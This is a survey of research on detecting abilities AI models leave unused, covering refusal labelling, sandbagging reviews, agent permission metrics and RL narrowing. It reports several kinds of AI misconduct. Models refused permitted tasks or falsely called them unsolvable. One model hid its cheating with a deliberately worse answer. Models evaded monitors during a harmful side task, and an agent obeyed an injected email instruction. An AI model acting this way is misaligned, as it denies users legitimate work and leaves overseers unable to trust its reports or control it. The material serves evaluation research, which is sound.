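Some AI labellers carried on with the hacking challenge instead of grading it, so evaluators have to state clearly in the prompt that the job is to grade. Labellers also sometimes report content that is not in the transcript. Asking them for an explanation and the relevant message numbers makes such errors easier to catch. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2025) has three models review each transcript and reports a detection if their average confidence is at least 5 out of 10.

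To check a labeller, the evaluator compares its labels with human ones. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that really contain the sign, and recall is the share of transcripts containing the sign that the labeller flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a labeller flags 100 of 1,000 transcripts as refusals, and a person confirms 90 of them. Precision is 90%, but recall is unknown because nobody has checked the other 900 transcripts. If the person reads a random 90 of those and finds two refusals, the labeller has probably missed about 20 in all. Recall is then about 82% (90/110), and F1 is 0.86. The estimate is rough, since finding two refusals in 90 transcripts is compatible with anything from about two to 70 missed refusals among the 900.

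Dubois and colleagues checked their refusal labeller against human labels on 400 transcripts. It reached an F1 of 0.998 for detecting refusals and chose the right one of four labels 99% of the time. One team member provided the human labels, having judged that refusals were objective enough for one person to label. During the check, the team had to widen its definition of "indirect refusal" to include models that abandoned a task by claiming that it was unsolvable or that the test environment was faulty. Subtler signs, such as an abandoned approach, would probably produce more disagreement and need several human readers.

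### What AISI found in 6,390 transcripts

AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) shows how much a score can leave out. AISI ran nine models from two developers on 71 hacking challenges, ten times each, with up to 2.5 million tokens per run. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the challenges at least once, two to four times as many as models from early 2024. AISI labelled the models A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, by developer and release date, instead of naming them.

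About 30% of B4's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of B4's messages in these were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually submitted this refusal through the answer tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve the tasks B4 had never tried. With B5, 10% of transcripts contained a refusal and 31% contained a warning about the developer's usage policy.

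Other models gave up more gradually. The scaffold was designed for a tool call in every message, but B1, B2 and B3 made one in fewer than 75% of theirs. On ten challenges they failed, they used 20% to 60% of their messages to say that the task was unsolvable, ask for more information or tell the user what to do. A1 wrote long, emotional messages of resignation, including one that began "My dearest friend".

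A3 and A4 also used hardly any reasoning tokens, although AISI had set the reasoning models to high effort and allowed up to 4,096 reasoning tokens per message. A4 was still one of the two models that solved 55% of the challenges, so the unused tokens may not have mattered much.

Message counts and word searches are easy to verify, but the figures on giving up are less well supported because they come from GPT-4.1, whose labels AISI only spot-checked. GPT-4.1 labelled one message at a time, which had proved more reliable than reading whole transcripts. This cost about £300 for 90 transcripts, so covering all 6,390 could have cost around £21,000.

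### Why a sign needs a rerun

AISI could not tell whether its models would have solved more challenges without the refusals and the missing tool calls. Giving up can cause a failure, but an agent may also give up because it is already failing, and the two cases look much the same in a log. Suppose a model succeeds in 35% of its runs and refuses in another 30%. Without the refusals, its success rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%, depending on how many of the refused tasks it can do.

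The evaluator narrows this range by rerunning the task with one constraint changed, such as the prompt, the token budget or a faulty tool, and everything else the same. As in any elicitation, the change must not supply the ability. The evaluator can tell an agent to keep working, but not that its second idea was the right one.

The evaluator also has to rerun the tasks with nothing changed, because some failed runs would succeed on a second attempt by chance. For example, if an agent stopped early in 50 failed runs, and 20 succeed when rerun with an instruction to keep working but 12 succeed when rerun without it, the gain is eight runs, or 16 percentage points. Treating the two sets of reruns as independent, the 95% interval for that gain is about −2 to 34 points, so 50 runs are too few to be sure the instruction has any effect. With 200 runs in each condition and the same success rates,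 the interval would be about 7 to 25 points.

If the rerun makes no difference, the agent may still have the ability, because a second obstacle can remain after the first is removed. For example, an agent that stops refusing may then find that its decompiler does not work. Changing one thing at a time identifies causes, and a final rerun with all the helpful changes together gives the best estimate of what the agent can do.

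Tasks logged during actual use are harder to rerun because the evaluator needs a copy of the files and services as they were at the time. The evaluator also shouldn't resend real emails to test whether an agent could have written better ones.

### Anthropic's reviews of capability tests

A system card is an AI company's report on a new model's abilities and risks. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes a review of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, some of them from unfinished versions of the model. Anthropic did a similar review for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It reviewed all 403 transcripts from the final model's non-biological tests and a random 597 from biological tests. The biological transcripts came from a "helpful-only" version, trained without the usual safeguards because the normal model tends to refuse such tasks.

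Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort, and separately for anything concerning. A researcher then read all 20 transcripts, or parts of transcripts, that scored above 1 on the first scale or above 3 on the second. All of them came from the final model's work on AI research tasks.

Most of these cases did not involve hiding an ability. In four, the model found a way to cheat, decided against it and accepted a lower score. In another four, it followed an instruction to make only certain improvements while the scaffold kept prompting it to do more. In five, it objected to a task on ethical grounds after it had submitted a good answer. A low score or a refusal in a transcript can therefore reflect restraint, and some of the refusals did not affect the result.

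In one transcript that Anthropic classed as possible sandbagging, Mythos Preview had to train a model and submit its predictions. Mythos Preview used administrator access to find the correct answers and could have submitted predictions with almost no error. It wrote in its reasoning that this would look suspicious, and it chose a version with an error of 0.89, which still passed easily. If that reasoning is reliable, Mythos Preview was hiding its cheating rather than its ability. Anthropic did not consider this a central example of sandbagging, but it found the behaviour concerning and had not seen it in similar tests of earlier Claude models.

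Finding one doubtful case in 1,000 is reassuring only about sandbagging that the grader could recognise. Anthropic mentions no human check of the roughly 980 transcripts that scored below the thresholds. If the model concealed an ability in 1% of those, the review missed about ten cases. Dubois and colleagues warn that AI graders sometimes favour outputs from similar models, and in this review one Claude model graded another. Because the biological transcripts came from the helpful-only version, they are weak evidence about whether the final model would hold back on biology.

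A model might also underperform without writing down any reason. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone should rely on a model to state a plan to underperform in its visible reasoning. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview's reasoning contained hidden codes by training one copy of the base model on the original text and another on a paraphrase. Both did about equally well at mathematics, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. Anthropic adds that this does not prove the model writes down everything a monitor would need. In a separate test, Anthropic instructed models to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 4–5% of runs under realistic conditions, compared with 0–3% for Opus 4.6, largely because its reasoning did not mention the side task.

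More recent models add to this concern. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 had found no sandbagging. This appears to refer to monitored use, where a model has less reason to hide an ability than in a dangerous-capability test. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic examined internal activity as well as text. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the model treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a real choice, in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. This suggests that some of what drives a model's choices in a test may never appear in the transcript. It does not mean that Mythos 5.2 underperformed in 43% of cases, and cheema criticises the system card for containing little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

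### Permissions held and tools used

Logs also record which tools an agent was allowed to use. An unused permission differs from an unused ability because it is a property of the deployed system rather than the model. An agent may be allowed to delete files without knowing which ones to delete, or may know how to delete them but not be allowed to. Unused permissions also create their own risk, since a mistake or a malicious instruction could lead the agent to use them immediately.

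Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, measure this risk step by step. If Aₜ is the set of tools the agent can reach at step t, and Pₜ is the set that the step requires, total exposure over T steps is

Σₜ |Aₜ \ Pₜ|

which counts the tools at each step that are within reach but not required. Some of these the agent will need later, some it has finished with, and some the task never requires. Yu and colleagues call the persistence of permissions the agent has finished with "privilege creep". They also count the permissions left after the last step, which they call residual privilege debt.

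The researchers compared four ways of granting permissions on 12 invented office and cloud-computing tasks. Average exposure was 117 when the agent had every tool in its field, 26 when it had only the tools for its task, and 13 when it received each tool when first needed and then kept it. Shortening the list of tools did not reduce privilege creep, which was 13 in all three cases. It fell to zero only when permissions expired after each step, and that result was guaranteed because the researchers had told the system what each step required.

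They then tried one email task with a small model, Qwen2 7B, and planted an instruction to send a second message to an outsider. The model tried to obey every time. The second message went out in all nine runs with lasting permissions and in none of the three with expiring ones. This shows that expiry can contain an attack, but one task and one small model are little evidence of how often expiry would matter.

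Exposure counts what an agent could reach. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OVERACT*, look at what it did reach for, using the scope inflation ratio:

scope inflation = number of tools used / smallest number of tools needed

Seven models were given 720 requests in areas such as banking and healthcare. An agent asked for an account balance, for example, needs one tool but may also fetch recent transactions. The average ratio ranged from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The ratio stayed close to 1 on precise requests and reached about 2.7 on vague ones.

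An agent can have a ratio near 1 and still choose the wrong tools. If it needs two tools and uses one right one and one wrong one, it scores 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report recall, the share of needed tools that the agent used. DeepSeek-v3 had the lowest scope inflation but also the lowest recall, which suggests it left out tools it needed. For an evaluator looking for unused ability, a needed tool that the agent never called is more informative than spare tools.

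### A worked log

An office agent holds permissions for 12 tools. Its task takes ten steps, each needing one tool. It reads files in steps 1 to 4, edits a spreadsheet in steps 5 to 7 and sends emails in steps 8 to 10. It also opens the calendar, which the task did not require, so it used four tools but needed only three.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Used share of permissions | 4 / 12 | 0.33 |
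| Scope inflation | 4 / 3 | 1.33 |
| Total exposure | (12 − 1) × 10 | 110 |
| Exposure from tools never needed | 9 × 10 | 90 |
| Exposure from tools not yet needed | 4 (spreadsheet) + 7 (email) | 11 |
| Exposure from tools no longer needed | 6 (files) + 3 (spreadsheet) | 9 |
| Permissions left at the end | all 12 | 12 |

An agent that did the task perfectly would have used three of the 12 tools, for a used share of 0.25. This agent's share was 0.33 because it also opened the calendar, which did not improve the work. A used share of 0.33 therefore does not mean that the agent is using a third of its potential. The used share of permissions is different from an exercised share, which compares levels of performance.

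These figures also depend on how the evaluator counts permissions. If the operator split the email permission into reading, drafting and sending, the agent would hold 14 permissions and exposure would rise to at least 130, although the agent could do nothing new. Exposure grows with the number of steps, so it is useful for comparing ways of granting permissions for the same task but not for comparing different tasks. Someone also has to decide which permissions each step needed, which is much easier for an invented task than for real work.

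### What it costs to withdraw an unused permission

People usually try to bring out an ability that an agent isn't using, but they usually remove a permission it isn't using. Security engineers call this second practice the principle of least privilege, which holds that a program should have only the authority its current task requires. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that summarises an email. If the agent can also send, forward and delete messages, and the email contains an attacker's instructions, the only protection is for the model to refuse them, whereas without those tools the attacker has nothing to exploit.

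Unneeded permissions can also lead models to make unnecessary calls. When Zhang and colleagues added unnecessary tools to models' lists of permitted tools, the number of such calls rose roughly in proportion, while recall hardly changed. In the worked log, withdrawing the nine tools the task didn't need would cut exposure from 110 to 20 and prevent the detour into the calendar. Granting the other three only when needed, and having them expire after each use, would cut exposure to zero.

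The same log can't show whether next month's task may require one of the nine. An agent can also lose a fallback, such as a second way to find a document when the first fails. Iyer and Babu propose measuring such failures with an over-block rate, the share of tasks requiring authorisation that fail because a legitimate tool never became available. Their system reveals a risky tool only when the task requires it and a trusted source has confirmed the authorisation. In their tests, the system blocked the attacks aimed at withheld tools and agents still completed the tasks, but the protection failed when attackers could forge the confirmation.

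Without the extra calls, users lose some help they would have welcomed. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people rated 340 of these calls. They wanted 11.8% of them, were neutral about 17% and did not want the rest. For vague requests, they wanted 15.6%. When agents reviewed their own calls and removed the unjustified ones, scope inflation on moderately specific and vague requests fell from 2.28 to 1.68, but recall also fell, from 0.94 to 0.89.

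Withdrawing an agent's permission to use a tool also affects measurement, because its logs will then contain no uses of that tool, however skilled the model is. An operator who wants to know what the model could do with the tool can still make it available in an isolated test environment, where a mistake does no harm.

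## Whether reinforcement learning narrows the solutions a model uses

Training can hide a skill, much as taking away a tool can. A model may stop using one method because training made another much more likely, and its usual answers won't show whether it can still use the first.

Most of the evidence concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with a known result, and training makes correct answers more likely. Developers use RLVR to improve models at mathematics and programming, but it may also reduce solution coverage, which is the set of problems a model solves, or the set of distinct ways it finds to solve one problem, within a given number of attempts.

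### How one path crowds out another

Suppose a model faces 100 problems and has two useful ways to start: writing an equation or working backwards from the final result. The equation solves 80 of the problems, and only working backwards solves the other 20. Before training, the model writes the equation in 60% of attempts, works backwards in 2% and does something useless in the rest. Training with GRPO, a common form of RLVR, then goes as follows:

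1. The model makes eight attempts at a problem, and a program marks each one right or wrong.
2. Training makes attempts with above-average marks more likely and the others less likely. If all eight get the same mark, the group has no effect.
3. On the 80 equation problems, about 98% of groups contain both right and wrong attempts, so almost every group makes the equation more likely.
4. On the other 20, there is a 0.98⁸, or 85%, chance that none of the eight attempts works backwards. Such a group contains only failures, so it neither rewards working backwards nor penalises the equation.
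5. The same weights handle all 100 problems, so the preference for equations spreads to the 20 where they fail. Once the model works backwards in only 0.5% of attempts, 96% of the groups on those problems contain only failures.

If the model ends up writing the equation in 95% of attempts and working backwards in 0.01%, the share of problems it solves changes like this:

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
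|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 76% |
| 5 | 81% | 80% |
| 256 | 99.9% | 80.5% |

An ideal version of the training would not narrow the solutions a model uses. In Li and Liu's formula, the reward multiplies the odds of every right answer by the same factor, so working backwards would become more common on the 20 problems that need it. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the narrowing to the small number of attempts the training uses at a time.

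Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, analyse an idealised model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. They prove that reinforcement learning concentrates the model on the strategies that worked most often on related training problems. If none of those strategies solves a new problem, the model loses the ability to solve it. But if a rare, useful strategy is among them, training makes it more common, and coverage can grow.

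### The crossover

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1 on six benchmarks, from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to the AIME competition. They also tested models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on programming and a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about images.

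Models trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) did better than their base models when each had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and generally overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

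Most of the gain in pass@1 came before pass@256 fell. On test problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1% in the first 150 training steps, while pass@256 hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 gained 3 more points and pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 63.9%. The crossover didn't appear on MATH500, an easier set, where the model trained for 150 steps was still a point ahead of the base model at 256 attempts.

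Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR helps a model find solutions it could already produce and does not teach it new ones. As further evidence, they found that the base model assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) disputes the conclusion and attributes the late loss to overtraining. If a model gets a problem right once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is practically 1. More training on that problem cannot widen coverage, but it can still narrow the range of methods the model uses. Chen and colleagues also found that a 7-billion-parameter model became able to solve some problems during training that the base model had failed 256 times. Pass@256 still fell, because the model lost more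 problems than it gained.

A model may therefore have learned something new even if its pass@256 fell, but the newly solved problems don't prove that it did. A model that solves a problem in 0.2% of attempts will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time, so it may already have been able to solve some of these problems before reinforcement learning.

### Guessing and Cover@τ

With enough attempts, a model may also find the right answer by luck. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) give the example of a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. A base model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts. But guessing at random among the 30 answers would solve about 99% of the problems within 128 attempts.

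Yue and colleagues looked for such guesses by reading the model's reasoning. The base model got 25 of the hardest GSM8K questions right, and for 24 of them it found at least one sound solution. On the hardest AIME problems, the figure was five out of six, excluding one ambiguous case. The team also found the crossover in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a set of tests. Guessing may therefore exaggerate the crossover on some benchmarks, but it probably doesn't fully explain it.

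Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure that requires a minimum level of reliability. If pᵢ is the model's success rate on problem i, then

Cover@τ = share of problems with pᵢ ≥ τ

Cover@0.2, for example, is the share of problems that the model solves in at least 20% of its attempts. In the example with two paths, training lowers Cover@0.01 from 100% to 80%, leaves Cover@0.5 at 80%, and raises Cover@0.8 from 0% to 80%.

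Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weight k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹. With one attempt, every threshold counts equally. With 256 attempts, more than 99% of the weight falls on thresholds below 2%, so pass@256 mostly measures whether the model ever succeeds.

The choice of threshold can change which training method looks best. Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two kinds of algebra problem and tested it on integration. The table compares GRPO with PPO, another common method, and with KL-Cov, which is designed to keep the model's choices varied.

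| Training | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 55.7% | 39.7% |
| GRPO | 59.7% | 66.0% | 48.7% |
| PPO | 57.9% | 60.0% | 55.7% |
| KL-Cov | 58.6% | 62.0% | 56.3% |

GRPO has the best pass@1 and Cover@0.2, but it falls behind both other methods when the model has to be right 80% of the time.

A high threshold excludes rare abilities as well as lucky guesses. Working backwards, which the model does in 2% of attempts, would not count towards Cover@0.2. Cover@0.8 is therefore more useful when nobody will check the answers, and pass@k is more useful when someone will check them and they are hard to guess.

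### Which problems a model loses

The same change in pass@k can occur when a model stops solving a few problems or when it stops solving many and starts solving others, so Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared models question by question. They counted a question as kept if the model solved it at least once both before and after RLVR, gained if it did so only after, and lost if only before. In the comparisons below, each model made between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question, on mathematics, science, logic, coding and factual questions.

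| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

All five models lost more questions than they gained, but kept far more than they lost. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost about 7% of the questions its base model had solved, and the two 14-billion-parameter models lost about 1%. Size may not explain the smaller loss, since the two larger models also had different base models and training.

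Much of ProRL's benefit was that it more reliably solved questions its base model could already solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL succeeded on 96% of questions with one attempt and the base model on 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL succeeded on 28% with one attempt and the base model on 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model reached 40% and ProRL 30%.

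If the two-path explanation is right, the losses should fall on problems that the base model rarely solves. Zhou tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. Zhou defined "boundary" problems as those that the base model solves in fewer than 10% of attempts but has a better than 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts, which requires a success rate of at least about 0.2%. At a 1% success rate, a group of eight attempts contains no success 92% of the time. Over three training runs, the model lost an average of 654 boundary problems from a diagnostic set of 3,000, and its pass@256 on boundary problems fell by 39 points.

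Zhou then changed the training to keep the model close to the base model, instead of applying GRPO, on any problem the base model had failed in all eight trial attempts. The number of lost boundary problems fell to 91. On Omni-MATH, pass@1 was 29.0%, compared with 25.1% for ordinary GRPO, and pass@256 was 73.0%, compared with 68.3%. The improvement supports the explanation, though only for mathematics and one model.

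An average can hide such losses. Ordinary GRPO lowered pass@256 on Omni-MATH only from 69.1% to 68.3%, because most problems in that benchmark were not at the boundary.

### Giving the model the opening

A model could lose a solution because it can no longer carry it out or because it no longer starts it. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) distinguished these causes using Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution, so they measured coverage as the share of these that the model found in 320 attempts per problem. They grouped the solutions by opening, meaning the first number and the first operation.

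Between steps 50 and 275 of PPO training on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, pass@1 rose from 5% to 29% and coverage fell by 67%, from 0.337 to 0.111. Coverage also halved on problems that the model solved at both points. In a second 3-billion-parameter model, trained with GRPO, coverage fell by 43%. The first model's comparison starts at step 50 because fewer than 3% of its answers were in the right format before training, which kept its initial coverage down to 0.097. Its 67% fall is therefore from a peak during training, not from the original model.

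Zhou and Li measured how much less likely the model became to write a range of valid solutions during training. Most of the drop came at the start of a solution. The drop per token before the end of the first operation was 16 times as large as in the rest of the solution with PPO, and 11 times as large with GRPO.

They then supplied an opening and let the model continue. For example, with the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, the prompt might end with "Let me try: 4 *". A continuation counted as a success only if it reached the target by a solution with that opening. Success by this measure rose from 0.018 without the opening to 0.212 with it for PPO, and from 0.104 to 0.188 for GRPO.

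Supplying a correct first step makes a short puzzle easier, so part of this increase comes from the hint. Two comparisons suggest that the model also had some ability of its own. Finishing the calculation at random from the same opening would succeed only about 7% of the time. With the opening supplied, the model's success rate also rose from 11% at step 50 to 21% at step 275, so training had improved its ability to finish solutions that it was starting less often.

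The clearest case is a group of 28 openings that the model used at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied these openings, the later model completed 53% of its attempts, about the same share as the earlier model. An evaluator who read only the later model's unprompted answers would have wrongly concluded that it could no longer carry out these solutions, because it had stopped starting them on its own.

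Telling the model to use a different method recovered little of the lost variety, raising coverage only from 0.111 to 0.125. Zhou and Li had more success changing the weights. They moved some of the network's later layers (20 to 28) part of the way back to their values at step 50, which raised coverage to 0.152 without lowering pass@1.

Longer problems are harder to test this way because a model has more chances to make a mistake after the opening. On two mathematics benchmarks, Zhou and Li gave trained models first calculations that the base models had used but the trained models had not. The trained models then reached a correct answer 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH500. RLVR also made first calculations less varied in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, but pass@64 stayed almost the same, so a model can use fewer methods and still solve about as many problems.

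### What the gain on one attempt consists of

RLVR can also raise a score by helping a model finish before it runs out of tokens. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, studied 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained from models that already reasoned at length before answering. The study splits the change in pass@1 into three parts:

- finishing, or giving an answer within the token budget;
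- reliability, or being right once finished;
- reach, or solving problems that the base model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse.

Suppose a base model finishes 50% of its attempts and gets 80% of those right, for a pass@1 of 40%. After training, it finishes 80% and gets 90% of those right, for a pass@1 of 72%. If reach is zero, finishing accounts for 27 points of the 32-point gain (0.30 × 0.90) and reliability for the other 5 (0.50 × 0.10).

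At budgets of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change in score on physics and mathematics. Where the base models had enough tokens, most of the gain was in reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved. After further attempts and a reading of the solutions, only 3.5% of these still counted as wins for the trained models. In most of the other cases, the base model solved the problem when given more attempts.

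Comparing models under a tight token limit can make RLVR look as if it taught a new ability. On problems where the trained models led at 4,000 tokens, they scored 0.68 and their base models scored 0.44. With 64,000 tokens, the base models reached 0.80. The study provides weaker evidence about narrowing, because eight attempts are too few to detect the loss of rare solutions.

### Training that keeps or widens coverage

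RLVR sometimes widens coverage. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics and tested it on BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solved. Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On 240 questions from several benchmarks, the number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's responses used an approach that did not appear in 16 attempts by the base model. Not all of these approaches are new, since an approach that the base model uses in 2% of its responses has about a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

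Supervised fine-tuning on example solutions often preserves more of the solutions a base model can find than reinforcement learning does. Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same problems with fine-tuning and with DAPO, a form of RLVR. Fine-tuning matched or improved on the base model's coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, DAPO solved 41% of problems with one attempt, compared with 36% for fine-tuning, but with 256 attempts fine-tuning solved 67% and DAPO 55%. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on solutions from a stronger one, raised pass@k at every number of attempts.

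These methods may widen coverage by teaching a model new solutions rather than preserving the ones it already had. Zhou and Li fine-tuned a model on Countdown solutions listed by a program. The model reached a coverage of 0.709, compared with 0.268 for GRPO, but its pass@1 was lower, at 33% to 43%. Showing it eight solutions per problem instead of one raised coverage from 0.471 to 0.766, so much of the variety probably came from the examples.

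Evolution strategies train a model without example solutions by making random changes to its weights, scoring the resulting models and moving the original towards the changes that scored best. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared this method with GRPO on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. GRPO gave larger average gains in pass@1. But after training on GSM8K, GRPO models scored lower than their base models on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons, whereas evolution strategies improved the average on both.

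RLVR may also narrow a model's solutions less when it follows other kinds of training. OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, went through supervised fine-tuning and training on preferences between answers before RLVR. Zhou and Li found that over these stages, pass@1 rose from 45% to 61% and pass@64 from 78% to 83%, while the variety of first calculations changed little.

These experiments all used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and most of the evidence comes from mathematics. For larger models, or for agents that work on long tasks, an evaluator would have to measure coverage directly. If the developer has kept earlier versions of the weights, the evaluator can divide the attempts between versions. On Countdown, splitting 64 attempts per problem equally between the versions from steps 50 and 275 raised coverage from 0.111 to 0.211, though pass@1 fell from 28% to 16%.

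## Testing whether an unused ability is dormant or gone

When a model does not do something, evaluators often have to work out whether the ability is dormant or gone without access to an earlier version of the weights. If it is dormant, a better prompt or a little fine-tuning may bring it back, which helps a developer who wants the ability but is a problem for one who tried to remove it.

There are three main ways to find out:

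- Direct request: ask for the ability explicitly, in several forms.
- Internal readout: look for the answer in the model's internal activity.
- Retraining: measure how much training it takes to restore the ability.

The test results are hard to interpret without another model for comparison. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the usual standard for "unlearning", the attempt to delete knowledge from a trained model. Unlearning succeeds if the model then behaves like one retrained from scratch without the data it was meant to forget. By the same standard, an ability is lost if the model is no closer to having it than a similar model that never had it.

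### When asking is enough

Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, had GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro write 300 short stories and pieces of advice about problems such as a conflict or a looming deadline. None of the texts solved the problem through a miracle, an unexplained coincidence or anything else without a cause. When Shigemura asked the same models for examples of such solutions, the models gave them in 80% to 87% of attempts.

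The models could list examples of miraculous endings, but listing them is a different task from writing a story, so this does not show that training had suppressed their use in stories. No story prompt required a miracle, and a human writer might have avoided one too. Shigemura labelled all the outputs alone and counted doubtful cases as having a cause. Even if the models used a miracle in 1% of stories, a sample of 300 would contain none about 5% of the time.

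A model's own statement that it lacks an ability is also weak evidence. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) analyses a single 86-turn conversation in which a model said it could not evaluate its own provider, although it readily evaluated other companies.

Whether a model can recall a fact can depend on how the question is asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the original passage up to where the fact appears, and as known if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage. Two of those questions asked about the fact in reverse. For example, a model may be able to name the club where Oasis played their first gig, but not the band that played its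 first gig at that club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer without reasoning first. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly.

Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. A model had to pass only one of two tests to count as encoding a fact, but four out of four to count as knowing it. If it had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would encode 99% of the facts and know 66%, even if recall were no harder than completing the passage. But the definitions would not explain which facts the models missed. The models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but recognised the right answers equally well in multiple-choice versions. For the strongest models, rare and popular facts differed by only a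 few percentage points in encoding, but often by more than 25 in recall.

### The inarticulate gap

In English, models often judge grammar better through the probabilities they assign to sentences than through their answers to questions. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, extended this comparison to 101 languages and 121,305 pairs of sentences, each pair differing in one inflection. They define the inarticulate gap as

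gap = accuracy from probabilities − accuracy when asked

The gap was 21.9 percentage points for Llama 3 (79.2% − 57.3%) and 19.8 points for TinyAya, a small multilingual model. It was −6.2 points for Gemma 4, which did better when asked.

These scores come from models that had gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions after its initial training on a large body of text (pretraining). Llama 3's gap was even larger before post-training, at 26.4 points, so post-training did not cause the model's difficulty in answering the question and may have reduced it slightly.

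The gap can be small even when a model cannot express what it knows. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, the gap averaged 23 points in the seven languages with the most text online but only 3.5 points in those with the least, where the probabilities were often little better than guessing. If comparing probabilities identifies the right sentence 54% of the time, and a model that cannot answer the question guesses correctly 50% of the time, the gap is only about 4 points. The low score from the probabilities may also understate the ability, since accuracy in languages with little text online rose when a short introduction in the same language came before each sentence.

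Probabilities can also exaggerate a loss. After post-training, the largest Gemma 4 model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76.1% when measured by the probabilities it gave to sentences, but only from 84.4% to 82.3% when it was asked. Most of the sentence pairs it newly got wrong were ones where its earlier preference had been weak. The format also changed, because Chen and Jumelet put the sentences inside a chat template when they tested the post-trained model. An evaluator looking only at probabilities might have concluded that the model had forgotten grammar it could still use when asked.

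### When a readout learns the task itself

Some information may never appear in a model's answers or output probabilities, so researchers look for it inside the network. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model's internal activity reveals what a user's request requires. The researchers labelled each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it would change something in the world, as booking a flight does.

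Linear probes were trained on the internal activity of four models, using 1,600 requests that each had three labels. On 920 new requests, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right 94% of the time. When the model itself classified the requests, with four examples in its prompt, it got all three right 68% of the time. In the other three models, the gap was between 25 and 38 percentage points.

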